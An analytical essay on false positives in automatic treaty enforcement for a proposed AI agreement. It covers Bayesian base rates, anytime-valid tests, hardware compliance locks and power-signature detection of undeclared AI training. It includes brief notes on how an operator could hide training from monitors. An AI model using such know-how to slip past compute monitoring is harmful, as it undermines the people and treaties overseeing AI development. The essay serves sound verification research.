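# Verification Error and False Positives under Automatic Enforcement Triggers

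## Automatic triggers in treaties and how a wrong finding sets them off

An automatic trigger is a treaty rule that requires a specified response to a specified finding, without a further political decision. Under most treaties that limit weapons, governments instead gather evidence about each other, argue over what it means, and then decide, sometimes years later, whether to respond. An automatic rule settles the response in advance, so a government tempted to cheat cannot count on its rivals' hesitation. But if the rule depends only on the finding, it also requires the response when the finding is wrong, which can happen because an instrument gives a false reading, lawful activity looks like a violation, or a hostile party forges evidence.

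Interest in automatic triggers has grown with proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and designers can build chips that log their own use. Monitoring could therefore be continuous, and engineers could link a response directly to a reading, even making chips switch themselves off. Missile negotiators in the 1980s had no comparable option.

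### From measurement to response

An error passes through several steps before it does harm. It begins in a measurement, such as a power reading or a log of chip use. A measurement beyond a set limit raises an alarm. The verifier, which is the international body or other party that collects and judges the evidence, investigates the alarm and may reach a finding, the conclusion that the evidence meets the treaty's test for a violation. The finding leads to a response, and the accused state reacts to it.

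Arms control practice deliberately separates inspectors' findings from the judgment that a party has broken a treaty. In *Witness for the Prosecution* (2005), Edward Ifft, a retired State Department official who helped run the US agency for on-site inspections, defines monitoring as gathering data and verification as a political-level judgment on whether a party is complying. Inspectors in the field may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This makes their visits less confrontational, and judging compliance may require information from many sources besides what one team saw on one day. Under the main US-Soviet treaties, the two governments took such ambiguities to a joint commission that met in secret. Multilateral treaties usually leave the collective judgment to an executive council or a board of governors.

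That political step can filter out errors, but it can also produce false alarms or fail to act on violations. Ifft recalls Cold War enforcers who were too willing to interpret earthquakes as nuclear explosions. Ifft also notes that the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea's non-compliance to the UN in 2003, and two years later neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly had acted. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of cheating and their commission could not resolve the charges. The case for automatic triggers is therefore based on a real weakness in the political step.

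How much evidence is enough is also a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The number mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. But Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither figure came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much remaining doubt a government would accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect the same choice in any AI agreement, because no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable and states will have to trade certainty against time, cost and the exposure of secrets.

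An automatic trigger moves this choice to the treaty negotiations, where diplomats have to write a test for a violation before anyone has seen the case it will apply to. The parties lose the chance to look at a particular reading and conclude that it has an innocent explanation. A narrower trigger leaves them part of that chance, for example by fixing the response but letting officials decide what the evidence shows.

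### An AI agreement as the running example

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, uses the 1963 story to make an argument about AI, and his article includes a reference case detailed enough to trace the effects of an error. In it, the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips. They prohibit such runs unless the developer has declared them and monitors can follow them. National law requires laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat receives narrow reports of chip use, compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and requests access to a site when the evidence suggests noncompliance. The parties agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what consequences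 follow.

Under this bargain, both countries keep developing AI, but each gives up some of its ability to surprise the other. Daley assumes rather than shows that both would want that, and concedes that a country expecting a lasting advantage from a large lead would have little reason to join. The joint secretariat would also be unusual. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari found in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the bilateral treaties in a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time.

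Daley does not say whether the consequence requires a political decision after the secretariat's finding. If the finding alone brings the consequence into effect under the treaty, the reference case has an automatic trigger.

Suppose a Chinese cloud provider spends a month running a popular chatbot, which is lawful because it involves no training. A software fault destroys two weeks of records, so the secretariat's comparison shows ten thousand chips drawing nearly full power with no declared purpose, and this raises a false alarm. If the secretariat then concludes that the gap meets the treaty's test for an undeclared run, the result is a false positive, a finding of violation against a party that complied. The fault and the busy chatbot are confounds, meaning instrument faults or lawful activities that produce the same signal as a violation.

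Suppose the provider really did train a large model in secret, splitting the work among sites too small to attract attention, and the secretariat noticed nothing. This would be a false negative, a real violation that produces no finding.

With the same instruments, a secretariat can usually reduce false positives only by accepting more false negatives, and vice versa. If it requires overwhelming evidence, it will accuse few innocent parties but miss more cheats. A false negative leaves the parties roughly where they would be without an automatic rule, apart from any false sense of security the rule gave them, while a false positive triggers the response. If cheating is rare, most alarms can be false even when the instruments are good.

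A correct finding may still not deserve much of a response. Ifft notes that missed deadlines, incomplete data and honest mistakes by industry are so widespread that a zero-tolerance policy would catch many countries, including the United States. Human officials overlook most of these lapses or raise them quietly. The text of an automatic rule would have to distinguish these lapses from serious violations, so negotiators would need to define Daley's phrase "significant breach."

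### Degrees of automaticity

The mildest automatic response is an inspection. Harack and colleagues discuss a speculative design in which a state could keep AI hardware in a sealed container and move it without revealing its location. The container would continuously send the verifier data about its own integrity. If the data stopped for longer than a set number of seconds, the state would automatically have to bring the container in for reinspection. A broken antenna would trigger this requirement just as tampering would. An innocent state would lose some time and some use of its machines, but the inspection would help expose the mistake before anyone judged whether the state had cheated.

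A stricter design imposes a penalty unless a vote stops it. UN sanctions on Iran returned this way in 2025, after the Security Council failed to adopt a resolution keeping them lifted. Governments can still exercise political judgment, but the burden now falls on those that doubt the evidence, who must assemble enough votes before a deadline. A divided body usually fails to act, which lets the penalty stand.

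A penalty that follows directly from a finding is heavier still. Ifft mentions that some multilateral agreements have built-in penalties, including fines, loss of a vote and expulsion from the executive council, but does not say how many of these take effect automatically. The UN Charter has a clear example from outside arms control. A member whose unpaid dues reach the amount owed for the previous two full years has no vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly decides that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. This works tolerably well because an accountant can establish the arrears. An undeclared training run is much harder to establish. In the reference case, a direct penalty might suspend reciprocal market access, one of the consequences Daley mentions, on the day of the secretariat's finding. The cloud provider's government could then produce the missing explanation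 only after the suspension had begun.

The most automatic trigger is the compliance lock, a hardware feature that stops or slows AI chips unless they hold a valid permission. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes one version, offline licensing, which gives each chip a finite budget of arithmetic operations. Firmware or circuitry counts the operations and shuts the chip down or severely slows it when the budget runs out. The operator must then get an extension from an outside authority. Harack and colleagues separate four steps in such an agreement: the state applies a rule, commits to a record of its actions, lets the verifier check the record, and faces enforcement if it fails the check. A lock can combine all four. Nobody needs to reach a finding about a particular state, because the designers decided every case when they wrote the firmware.

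*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes two ways to use the same hardware. In one, the devices only prove what their owners did with them. Nothing physically prevents a violation, and states decide whether to respond. In the other, the devices enforce an agreed ruleset automatically, and any change to the rules needs signatures from several key states or a large majority of participants. The signature requirement would make it hard for even the most powerful states to abandon the agreement on their own. But it is a serious drawback if a rule wrongly blocks lawful work, because the injured state may need its rivals' signatures to get its chips working again, unless the designers have provided for a partial or reversible stop.

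*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements. By its tables, six include locks, with kill-switches in four and offline licensing in three. Six of the eight also include challenge inspections, visits that one party can demand on suspicion. The count of locks overstates how many proposals include automatic enforcement, since a kill-switch may need a person to activate it. The 2025 proposal for flexible guarantees estimates that sufficiently secure devices and protocols could take several years to develop. Nearer-term plans separate detection from punishment. For smuggled chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends a follow-up investigation whenever there is reason for suspicion, and enforcement only if the investigation confirms a violation.

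### Why designers want triggers

One reason to make triggers automatic is that a political process lasting months would often be too slow. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI between rival powers and finds that, as computing power grows during the pause, a country advancing in secret reaches the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the others less time to respond. Daley argues that a regime that detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning.

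The other reason is that states are reluctant to accuse each other. In June 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, proposed a new inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty. Its main layer would be a monitoring network that draws on power-grid data, semiconductor exports, patterns in the use of cloud services and voluntary reports from equipment. On-site inspections would form a second layer. They also propose what they call a challenge right, made up of "automatic compute-anomaly triggers that bypass the state-accusation bottleneck". Under older treaties, a state that suspects another must formally request a challenge inspection, and according to the proposal, states have historically not done so when the suspect has a great power as its patron. If an anomaly in the data opens the case, no government has to make the accusation.

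The short post lists no cases to support this history, but the best-known example fits it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to demand challenge inspections since 1997, and none used it in the convention's first quarter-century. States had reasons for this besides fear of patrons, including that they could use other, less confrontational procedures, so we can't tell from the record how many more inspections an automatic trigger would have produced.

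In the Uppsala design, an anomaly triggers an inspection rather than a penalty, and the proposal leaves open what should follow if inspectors find something. This addresses the patron problem at the accusation stage, where it arises, and limits the harm from a false alarm to the harm from an inspection. That harm is not trivial, because a visit to a data centre can expose commercial and military secrets, and a state that could provoke anomalies at a rival's sites might get inspectors sent there repeatedly. The proposal lists calibration of the triggers among the work still to be done.

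### Agreements in force in December 2026

No international AI agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to contain an automatic trigger. The nearest thing to a general AI treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, relies on its members' reports to a conference of the parties and sets no automatic penalties. The newest arrangements are looser still. At a Washington summit in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The published account mentions no consequences for an incident. In November, nine governments, including the United States, agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners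 in AI Safeguard Accord*, which cites the Financial Times. That pact does not limit what its members build.

In the United States, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page safety accord at the White House on September 29. The accord states no consequences for companies that ignore it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Any trigger based on findings would probably need an international monitoring body, which exists only as an initiative led by Finland and Norway. Twenty other countries have signed the initiative and the EU supports it, but the United States continues to resist international regulation, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

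None of this is unique to AI. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) finds that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals has expired without a replacement.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This understanding points away from automatic responses, but it concerns the use of force and would not obviously cover a trade penalty or a chip that stops working. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will operate.

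## How many alarms would be false

Suppose the secretariat in Daley's reference case tests a site and the test raises an alarm. The chance that the site has broken the agreement depends on three numbers. The detection rate is the share of tests on violations that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of tests on compliant activity that do. The base rate is how common violations are among all the sites tested. Engineers can estimate the first two by trying out an instrument, but they can't estimate the base rate this way because it depends on how states choose to behave.

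### What a single alarm is worth

Suppose an agreement covers 200 sites, two of which are in violation. The verifier tests every site once, with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On average, the tests raise 1.9 alarms at the two violating sites and 1.98 at the 198 compliant ones. About half of all alarms are therefore false, even though the false-alarm rate is only 1%.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *q* for the false-alarm rate. A share *bd* of all sites are violators that raise an alarm, and a share (1 − *b*)*q* are compliant sites that raise one. The chance that an alarm is true is the violators' part of the total:

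*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*q*)

If only one site in 1,000 is in violation, the formula gives 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or about 9%. About ten out of eleven alarms from the same instrument would then be false.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of a violation after an alarm equal the odds beforehand multiplied by *d*/*q*, the likelihood ratio, which is 95 here. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991), a paper on Cold War treaties, used this form to explain why two governments can rationally disagree about the same evidence. If one thinks that one site in 100 is cheating and the other thinks it is one in 1,000, the first should put the chance that an alarm is true at 49% and the second at 9%.

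Computer security has the same problem. Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 2000 that intrusion-detection software needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful, because nearly all network traffic is innocent. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, criticized the field for still having no clear idea of what counts as a low rate. In the treaty example, for nine alarms in ten to be true with a 95% detection rate, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.1% if one site in 100 is in violation, and to about 0.01% if one in 1,000 is.

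### Testing again and again

A verifier would test each site repeatedly. If the false-alarm rate is *q* and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With weekly tests at 1%, a compliant site has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The 198 compliant sites together would produce about 103 false alarms a year, or two a week. If each one automatically triggered a penalty, the agreement would probably not last a year.

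The verifier could make each test stricter. A weekly false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per site would hold a compliant site's yearly chance of a false alarm to 5%. Holding the yearly chance of any false alarm across all 198 sites to 5% would require a weekly rate of about one in 200,000 per site, and a test that strict would miss many real violations.

Checking many indicators at once has a similar effect. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that tracks 1,000 attributes of each person, where an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. An innocent person would almost never match 15 attributes chosen in advance. But a system that flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. A secretariat could make the same mistake if it combined power data, chip logs and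 network traffic and raised an alarm at any sufficiently odd combination.

The 41% figure assumes that errors are independent from week to week. Many would instead recur, since a cooling system that imitates the power pattern of a training run will probably do so every week. In the extreme case, the same 1% of compliant sites trip the test every week and the others never do. A typical site's chance of a false alarm is then much lower than 41%, but there are as many false alarms as before, all at about two sites, and the verifier may mistake the repetition for confirmation. Pollanen writes that dependence of this kind raises the chance of at least one false alert. That can be true if the shared cause also raises each person's own error rate. If those rates are held fixed, positive dependence lowers the chance of at least one false alert and bunches the errors together.

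### Moving the threshold

Most instruments give a graded reading, and someone has to choose the level that counts as an alarm. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) uses the example of the treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion, with some error, and the inspecting government challenges the other side if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false challenges to lawful tests but lets more illegal tests go unchallenged.

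The table shows the same trade-off for a hypothetical instrument at four thresholds. Its readings follow a bell curve at compliant sites and the same curve shifted upward at violating ones. The size of the shift is chosen to match the 95% and 1% used above.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Alarms that are true, 2 violators in 200 | Alarms that are true, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 17% | 2% |
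| 1% | 95% | 49% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 89% | 45% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 98% | 86% |

No row is simply the best, and quoting only one of the two error rates can hide a bad choice. O'Neill gives the example of US Defense Secretary Harold Brown's 1979 description of how American intelligence rated its ability to verify treaties. A 90% or better chance of detecting a violation counted as "high confidence", and the rating did not include a false-alarm rate. A government could score 100% on that scale by declaring a violation whatever the evidence. O'Neill proposes plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The curve describes the instrument completely, but which point to choose on it depends on the user's expectations and values.

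Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for any fixed false-alarm rate, the test that detects the most violations raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds a cutoff. This ratio is how often violators produce a reading divided by how often compliant sites do. To build the test, the verifier starts with the readings that have the highest ratio and works down until alarms at compliant sites reach the allowed rate. Engineers measure detectors against this optimum. The simulated power meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) came within 0.04 of it when the operator did not try to hide the training.

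To calculate the ratio, though, the verifier has to know what a violation looks like, which depends on how a state chooses to cheat. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) extends hypothesis testing to a contest between an inspector and the party under inspection. According to the summary in *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), the inspector first fixes a false-alarm rate and assumes that the violator will cheat in whatever way is hardest to detect. The inspector then chooses the test least likely to miss a violation in that worst case, and finally works out which false-alarm rate is best.

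### How much evidence a response needs

Whether a 49% chance of a violation is enough depends on what happens next. Let *p* be the probability of a violation once the evidence is in, *F* the harm of acting against an innocent party and *M* the harm of not acting against a violator. Acting does harm only if the party is innocent, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F*. The expected harm of not acting is *pM*. Acting is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

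*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Doctors have a version of this rule. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues trace it to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who used it to work out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient without further tests. O'Neill's condition for accusing a treaty partner, which compares the values of four outcomes, reduces to the same rule.

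If *M* is 100 in arbitrary units, an inspection that does 1 unit of harm to an innocent state is justified once the probability of a violation passes about 1%. A trade suspension that does 50 units of harm requires a probability of 33%. A response that does 1,000 units, perhaps by shutting down a country's AI industry or setting off a military crisis, requires 91%. In the example with two violators among 200 sites, one alarm justifies the inspection and the suspension. If it also triggered the harshest response, the expected harm would be about 510 units, compared with 49 for doing nothing. At a base rate of one in 1,000, one alarm justifies only the inspection.

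One automatic threshold therefore cannot suit every response. If negotiators set it at 33% to suit trade sanctions, the verifier will pass up many cheap and useful inspections. Using the same threshold to trigger the harshest response would be disastrous. A treaty could instead set a separate standard of evidence for each response.

The numbers are less certain than the rule. *M* should count only the harm that the response would prevent, and mild responses usually prevent less. If an inspection averted 10 units of harm instead of 100, it would be justified only when the probability of a violation was at least about 9%. An alarm at the lower base rate, which gives a probability of 8.7%, would fall just short. Governments will also disagree about *F*, because a state that might lose its chips will consider a mistake more serious than its rivals do. But they can't avoid the question by leaving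 it out of the treaty. A treaty that demands 95% certainty before a penalty implies that punishing an innocent state is 19 times as bad as letting a violator go unpunished.

### Tests for continuous monitoring

Anytime-valid tests partly solve the problem of repeated testing. A researcher who keeps collecting data until the result looks significant will eventually find an effect, even if there is none. Statisticians have known this since at least the 1940s, and in 1954 Francis Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". An anytime-valid test keeps the false-alarm rate under a set limit however long and often the verifier checks the data. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain these tests as a betting game in which the verifier bets against the claim that a site complies, at odds that would be fair if it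 did.

Before each week's data arrive, the verifier fixes a rule that will turn them into a score. The score, called an e-value, can never be negative, and at a compliant site it must average 1 or less. A likelihood ratio meets this condition. Suppose the weekly test flags a compliant site 1% of the time, and the verifier bets that it would flag a violating site 20% of the time. A week with a flag then scores 20/1 = 20, and a quiet week scores 80/99, or about 0.81. At a compliant site the average is 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.81, which is 1. (The verifier could bet on the full 95% instead, but then a single quiet week would score 0.05 and wipe out almost all the evidence.)

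The verifier starts at 1 and multiplies by each week's score. It raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false-alarm rate the parties will accept over the life of the agreement. If α is 1%, the product has to reach 100. One stray flag at the start takes the product to 20, and about 14 quiet weeks bring it back to 1. Two flags in the first two weeks take it to 400, which raises the alarm.

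The guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. It implies that the chance that the product *ever* reaches 1/α at a compliant site is at most α. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who enters a fair game with one dollar and leaves on reaching 100 dollars. On average, the gambler leaves with at most one dollar, so the chance of reaching 100 dollars is at most one in 100. With the naive weekly test, the chance of a false alarm was 41% after one year and still rising.

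Covering many sites requires only a few more flags before an alarm. To keep the chance of a false alarm anywhere among 200 sites under 1%, the verifier divides the 1% among them and raises the alarm threshold from 100 to 20,000. A site that violated from the first week would then trigger an alarm after four flags in a row instead of two.

Late violations are a more serious problem, because each quiet week lowers the product. After 26 quiet weeks it is about 0.004, so a site that starts cheating in week 27 would have to trip the test four weeks in a row before the product reached 100. One fix is to split the opening stake among many bets, one for each week in which cheating might begin, and average the results, which Ramdas and colleagues show is valid. If the verifier spreads its stake over the 52 weeks of a year, three flags are enough.

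The limit of 1/α can also be stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a verifier that fixes the length of the monitoring period in advance can sometimes use a lower limit and catch violations sooner. However, the verifier may lose the guarantee if it keeps monitoring after that period ends. This approach might suit an agreement with a fixed term, but negotiators would have to reset the test whenever they extended the agreement.

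All of this holds only if the verifier's description of a compliant site is right. The scores have to average 1 or less under *every* lawful activity, whether the site is running a chatbot or a weather model. If some lawful workload trips the test in 10% of weeks instead of 1%, the product of the scores tends to grow, and the compliant site will eventually trigger an alarm, typically within a year. The average also has to stay at 1 or less whatever happened in previous weeks, so a persistent instrument fault breaks the guarantee. The verifier also can't multiply two scores calculated from the same data as though they were independent. Averaging them is always valid but gives weaker evidence.

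In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) studied repeated games in which such a test triggers punishment. The players cooperate until the test detects a deviation, then punish each other permanently. The anytime-valid version caps the chance of ever punishing players who have always cooperated, but the proof that it sustains cooperation covers only players who cheat the same way in every round. A second version, which tests the data in separate batches, can handle any pattern of cheating but loses the overall cap on false punishments. A treaty would face a similar choice with a state that cheats now and then.

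Capping the false-alarm rate also does not determine how likely an alarm is to be true, because that still depends on the base rate of violations. Conversely, *E-valuator*, a 2025 paper on checking the work of AI agents, shows that an accurate probability does not cap the false-alarm rate. If violations were very common, a verifier could accuse only the sites it correctly rated at least 99% likely to be cheating and still accuse most of the few that complied. A treaty has to state whether it promises a cap on the false-alarm rate or a minimum probability that an alarm is true.

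### When nobody knows the base rate

Nobody knows how common violations of an AI agreement would be. A new treaty would have no record of violations, and the records of older treaties leave out those that inspectors never found. So the figures of one in 100 and one in 1,000 above are only illustrations.

The base rate needed to justify each response can still be calculated. With a likelihood ratio of 95, one alarm justifies the inspection in the example above if at least one site in about 9,500 is in violation. It justifies the trade suspension if at least one in about 190 is, and the harshest response only if the figure is nearly one in ten. Governments that cannot agree on a base rate might still agree that it is above one in 9,500 and below one in ten. That would support automatic inspections and rule out automatic use of the harshest response on a single alarm, leaving only the suspension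 in dispute. Whatever the base rate, with *M* held at 100, the harshest response needs a likelihood ratio 1,000 times as high as the inspection does, because *F* is 1,000 times as large.

The verifier can use the overall alarm rate to estimate the base rate of violations. If it knows that 1% of compliant sites and 95% of violating ones raise an alarm, and 2% of all sites do, then about 1% of sites are probably in violation. With only 200 sites, though, the estimate is unreliable, because a 2% rate means four alarms, just two more than expected if every site complied, and that difference could easily be chance. The estimate will also be wrong if violators are better at hiding than the verifier assumed.

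The base rate isn't fixed, since states decide whether to cheat partly by looking at the monitoring. In the inspection game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe, violations become rarer when inspections get cheaper or more reliable, or when fines rise. In O'Neill's model, one government decides whether to cheat, knowing how good its rival's test is, and the rival decides whether to accuse. When the rival replaces a poor test (30% detection, 20% false alarms) with a much better one (76% and 10%), the chance of cheating falls from 53% to 12%, but the chance that a "guilty" reading is correct also falls, from 63% to 50%. The rival is better off overall, but a government that judged its system by the share of alarms that proved true would think the system had got worse. O'Neill chose the payoffs to illustrate the point, not to make predictions. With different payoffs, a better test can even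 slightly increase cheating, because the rival becomes more cautious about accusing.

Weissenberger handles the uncertainty by assigning probabilities to three kinds of partner: one who always complies, one who always violates, and one who would like to violate but can be deterred. If the deterrable kind is likely enough, the inspecting government should set its threshold to deter violations. If the partner almost certainly complies anyway, the best policy is close to not verifying at all, since most challenges would be mistakes. Deterrence fails completely if the threshold is even slightly too lenient, so Weissenberger suggests setting it a little stricter than necessary and accepting somewhat more false challenges.

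This conflicts with the rule based on *F* and *M*. If a trigger deterred every state, every alarm would be false, and a government that judged each case on its merits would never act. Its rivals would then have little reason to fear it. O'Neill notes that a government would gain by committing irrevocably to a threshold in advance, but doubts that any sensible one would do so without some mechanism to enforce the commitment, because it would sometimes have to accuse a partner it believed innocent. An automatic trigger is such a mechanism, but a government that uses one to deter must accept making those accusations.

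## Measurement error in monitoring AI computing

The 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate in the last section were only examples. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to measure real rates for instruments that could monitor an AI agreement. A verifier might meter the electricity of a whole data centre, watch the power or activity of single chips, re-run work that an operator has declared, estimate how much computation went into a model, or check where the chips are. Much of this research aimed to detect undeclared training, so the headline numbers usually measure detection. False alarms on lawful work matter more for an automatic trigger, but papers often report them further down or only in an appendix.

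### Facility power

When many chips train a large model together, their power draw rises and falls in a cycle of about a second. In each cycle the chips all compute at once, which takes roughly 55–80% of the time, and then exchange results, when power drops by about 30%. Inference, or running a finished model to answer users, usually has no shared cycle because requests arrive and finish at different times. A meter on a data centre's power supply could therefore distinguish training from inference without any data from the operator.

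The October 2026 study of facility power by Kimpson and colleagues tested a detector that follows the rhythm of training steps as it changes. Each step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip or a congested network link can lengthen the cycle for hours. The detector divides five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the typical strength in that frame. It then finds the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for each jump between frequencies. A training run produces a strong signal whose frequency drifts slowly, so its best path has a high average score. Random fluctuations score low because no smooth path through them stays strong for long. The method comes from sonar and from searches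 for gravitational waves.

The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows of simulated lawful activity would exceed it. When the simulated operator did not try to hide the training, the detector flagged at least 96% of training windows, and all of them if the rhythm was fairly steady. An ordinary meter would be enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

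For continuous monitoring, though, 1% per window is a high rate. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a compliant site would produce about three flags a day. The 1% is also approximate. The researchers set the threshold so that two of 200 simulated lawful traces exceeded it, and with a sample this small the true rate could easily be half or twice as high.

To judge a whole day, Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows in an anytime-valid test, described in the last section. Each window is ranked against 5,000 windows of simulated lawful activity, and its rank determines a score that multiplies a running total. A middle-ranked window multiplies the total by about 0.7, and one that only 1% of lawful windows would match multiplies it by 5. The highest possible score is about 35, so no single window can take the total from 1 to the alarm level, which is 1,000 for a false-alarm cap of 0.1%.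 In 2,000 simulated compliant days the test raised three false alarms, or 0.15%. With so few alarms, the 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 0.44%, which is consistent with the cap.

A verifier that restarted the test every day at 100 compliant sites would run it 36,500 times a year. It could expect up to about 36 false alarms a year at the 0.1% cap, and about 160 at the upper end of the interval. If it never restarted the test, it would expect at most 0.1 false alarms across all 100 sites for as long as the agreement lasted, but it would detect late violations more slowly.

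The detector responds to any steady cycle of about a second, and lawful work can produce one. Some operators dedicate a group of servers to reading users' prompts, and Kimpson and colleagues note that these may work in regular cycles under sustained load. Bulk jobs, such as running a model through thousands of test questions overnight, may do the same. Chips' own power management can also create cycles. On one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, it produced 0.31–0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied. These cycles should matter less at a large site, because different chips are out of step with each other. The combined ripple from 10,000 chips should be only about 100 times that of one chip, while the swing from 10,000 chips training together is 10,000 times that of one chip.

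In an appendix, the researchers simulated five loads that do not produce a trained model, including a repetitive non-AI program, a power-management cycle and chatbot requests that arrive in regular pulses. They ran these loads through three classifiers that had perfectly separated training from ordinary inference. With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate, all three classifiers labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time.

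The 1% rate is therefore an average over lawful work that included none of these loads. If they made up 2% of lawful windows, the overall rate would be about 2.9%. The extra errors would fall on the same few sites. If every window at a site scored in the top 1% of the lawful range, the day-long test would raise an alarm within 25 minutes. Gravitational-wave astronomers face a similar problem and discard signals that match a catalogue of known instrument frequencies. A verifier could keep such a list for each site, but it would need access to study the equipment and would become less able to detect training at the listed frequencies.

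In Daley's reference case, developers may lawfully train below the limit without declaring it, and small runs have the same rhythm as large ones. So does fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data. The detector does not measure the size of a run, so at a site that does permitted training, it could correctly detect training every day and raise a false alarm about a violation each time.

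The main limitation is that all of these power traces are simulated. For training, Kimpson and colleagues adapted a published model based on measured features of real chips and data centres. The published model's developers could not test it quantitatively because operators keep facility-scale measurements private. For inference, Kimpson's team built its own model and has not checked it against measured traces. False alarms come from lawful work, which here is mostly inference, so the estimated false-alarm rate depends mainly on the inference model, which has less support.

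### Power and activity of single chips

Measurements on real chips exist at a smaller scale. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a more recent data-centre chip, and sampled the current 10 million times a second in five-second recordings. The 930 recordings of undisguised work covered training and inference on 17 families of open language models, as well as 25 non-AI tasks such as sorting and matrix multiplication. A classifier trained on some model families and tested on others sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training stands out mainly because each step ends with a model update, when the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory and draws less power.

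An accuracy of 97% is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to about 7.5%. The classifier got about 32 of the 930 recordings wrong. If every error was training mistaken for inference, or inference mistaken for non-AI work, the false-alarm rate would be zero, because neither mistake would lead to a false accusation. If all 32 were recordings of lawful work labelled as training, the rate would be 32 out of 420, or about 7.5%.

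Gargiulo and Kulp also show how a false-alarm rate can look better than it is. They added a rule that relabels a recording as training if it contains the brief dip of a model update. They set the rule's threshold so that it relabelled none of the lawful recordings, which guaranteed that it added no false alarms. When they instead set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the version of the classifier. A chip has 17,280 five-second windows in a day, so even 0.6 points would mean about 100 extra flags per chip per day if a verifier treated every window as a separate test.

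The lawful work in this study was also simpler than the work data centres do. The models in the inference recordings only read text, whereas a chatbot also generates it. Each task ran alone, in a continuous loop.

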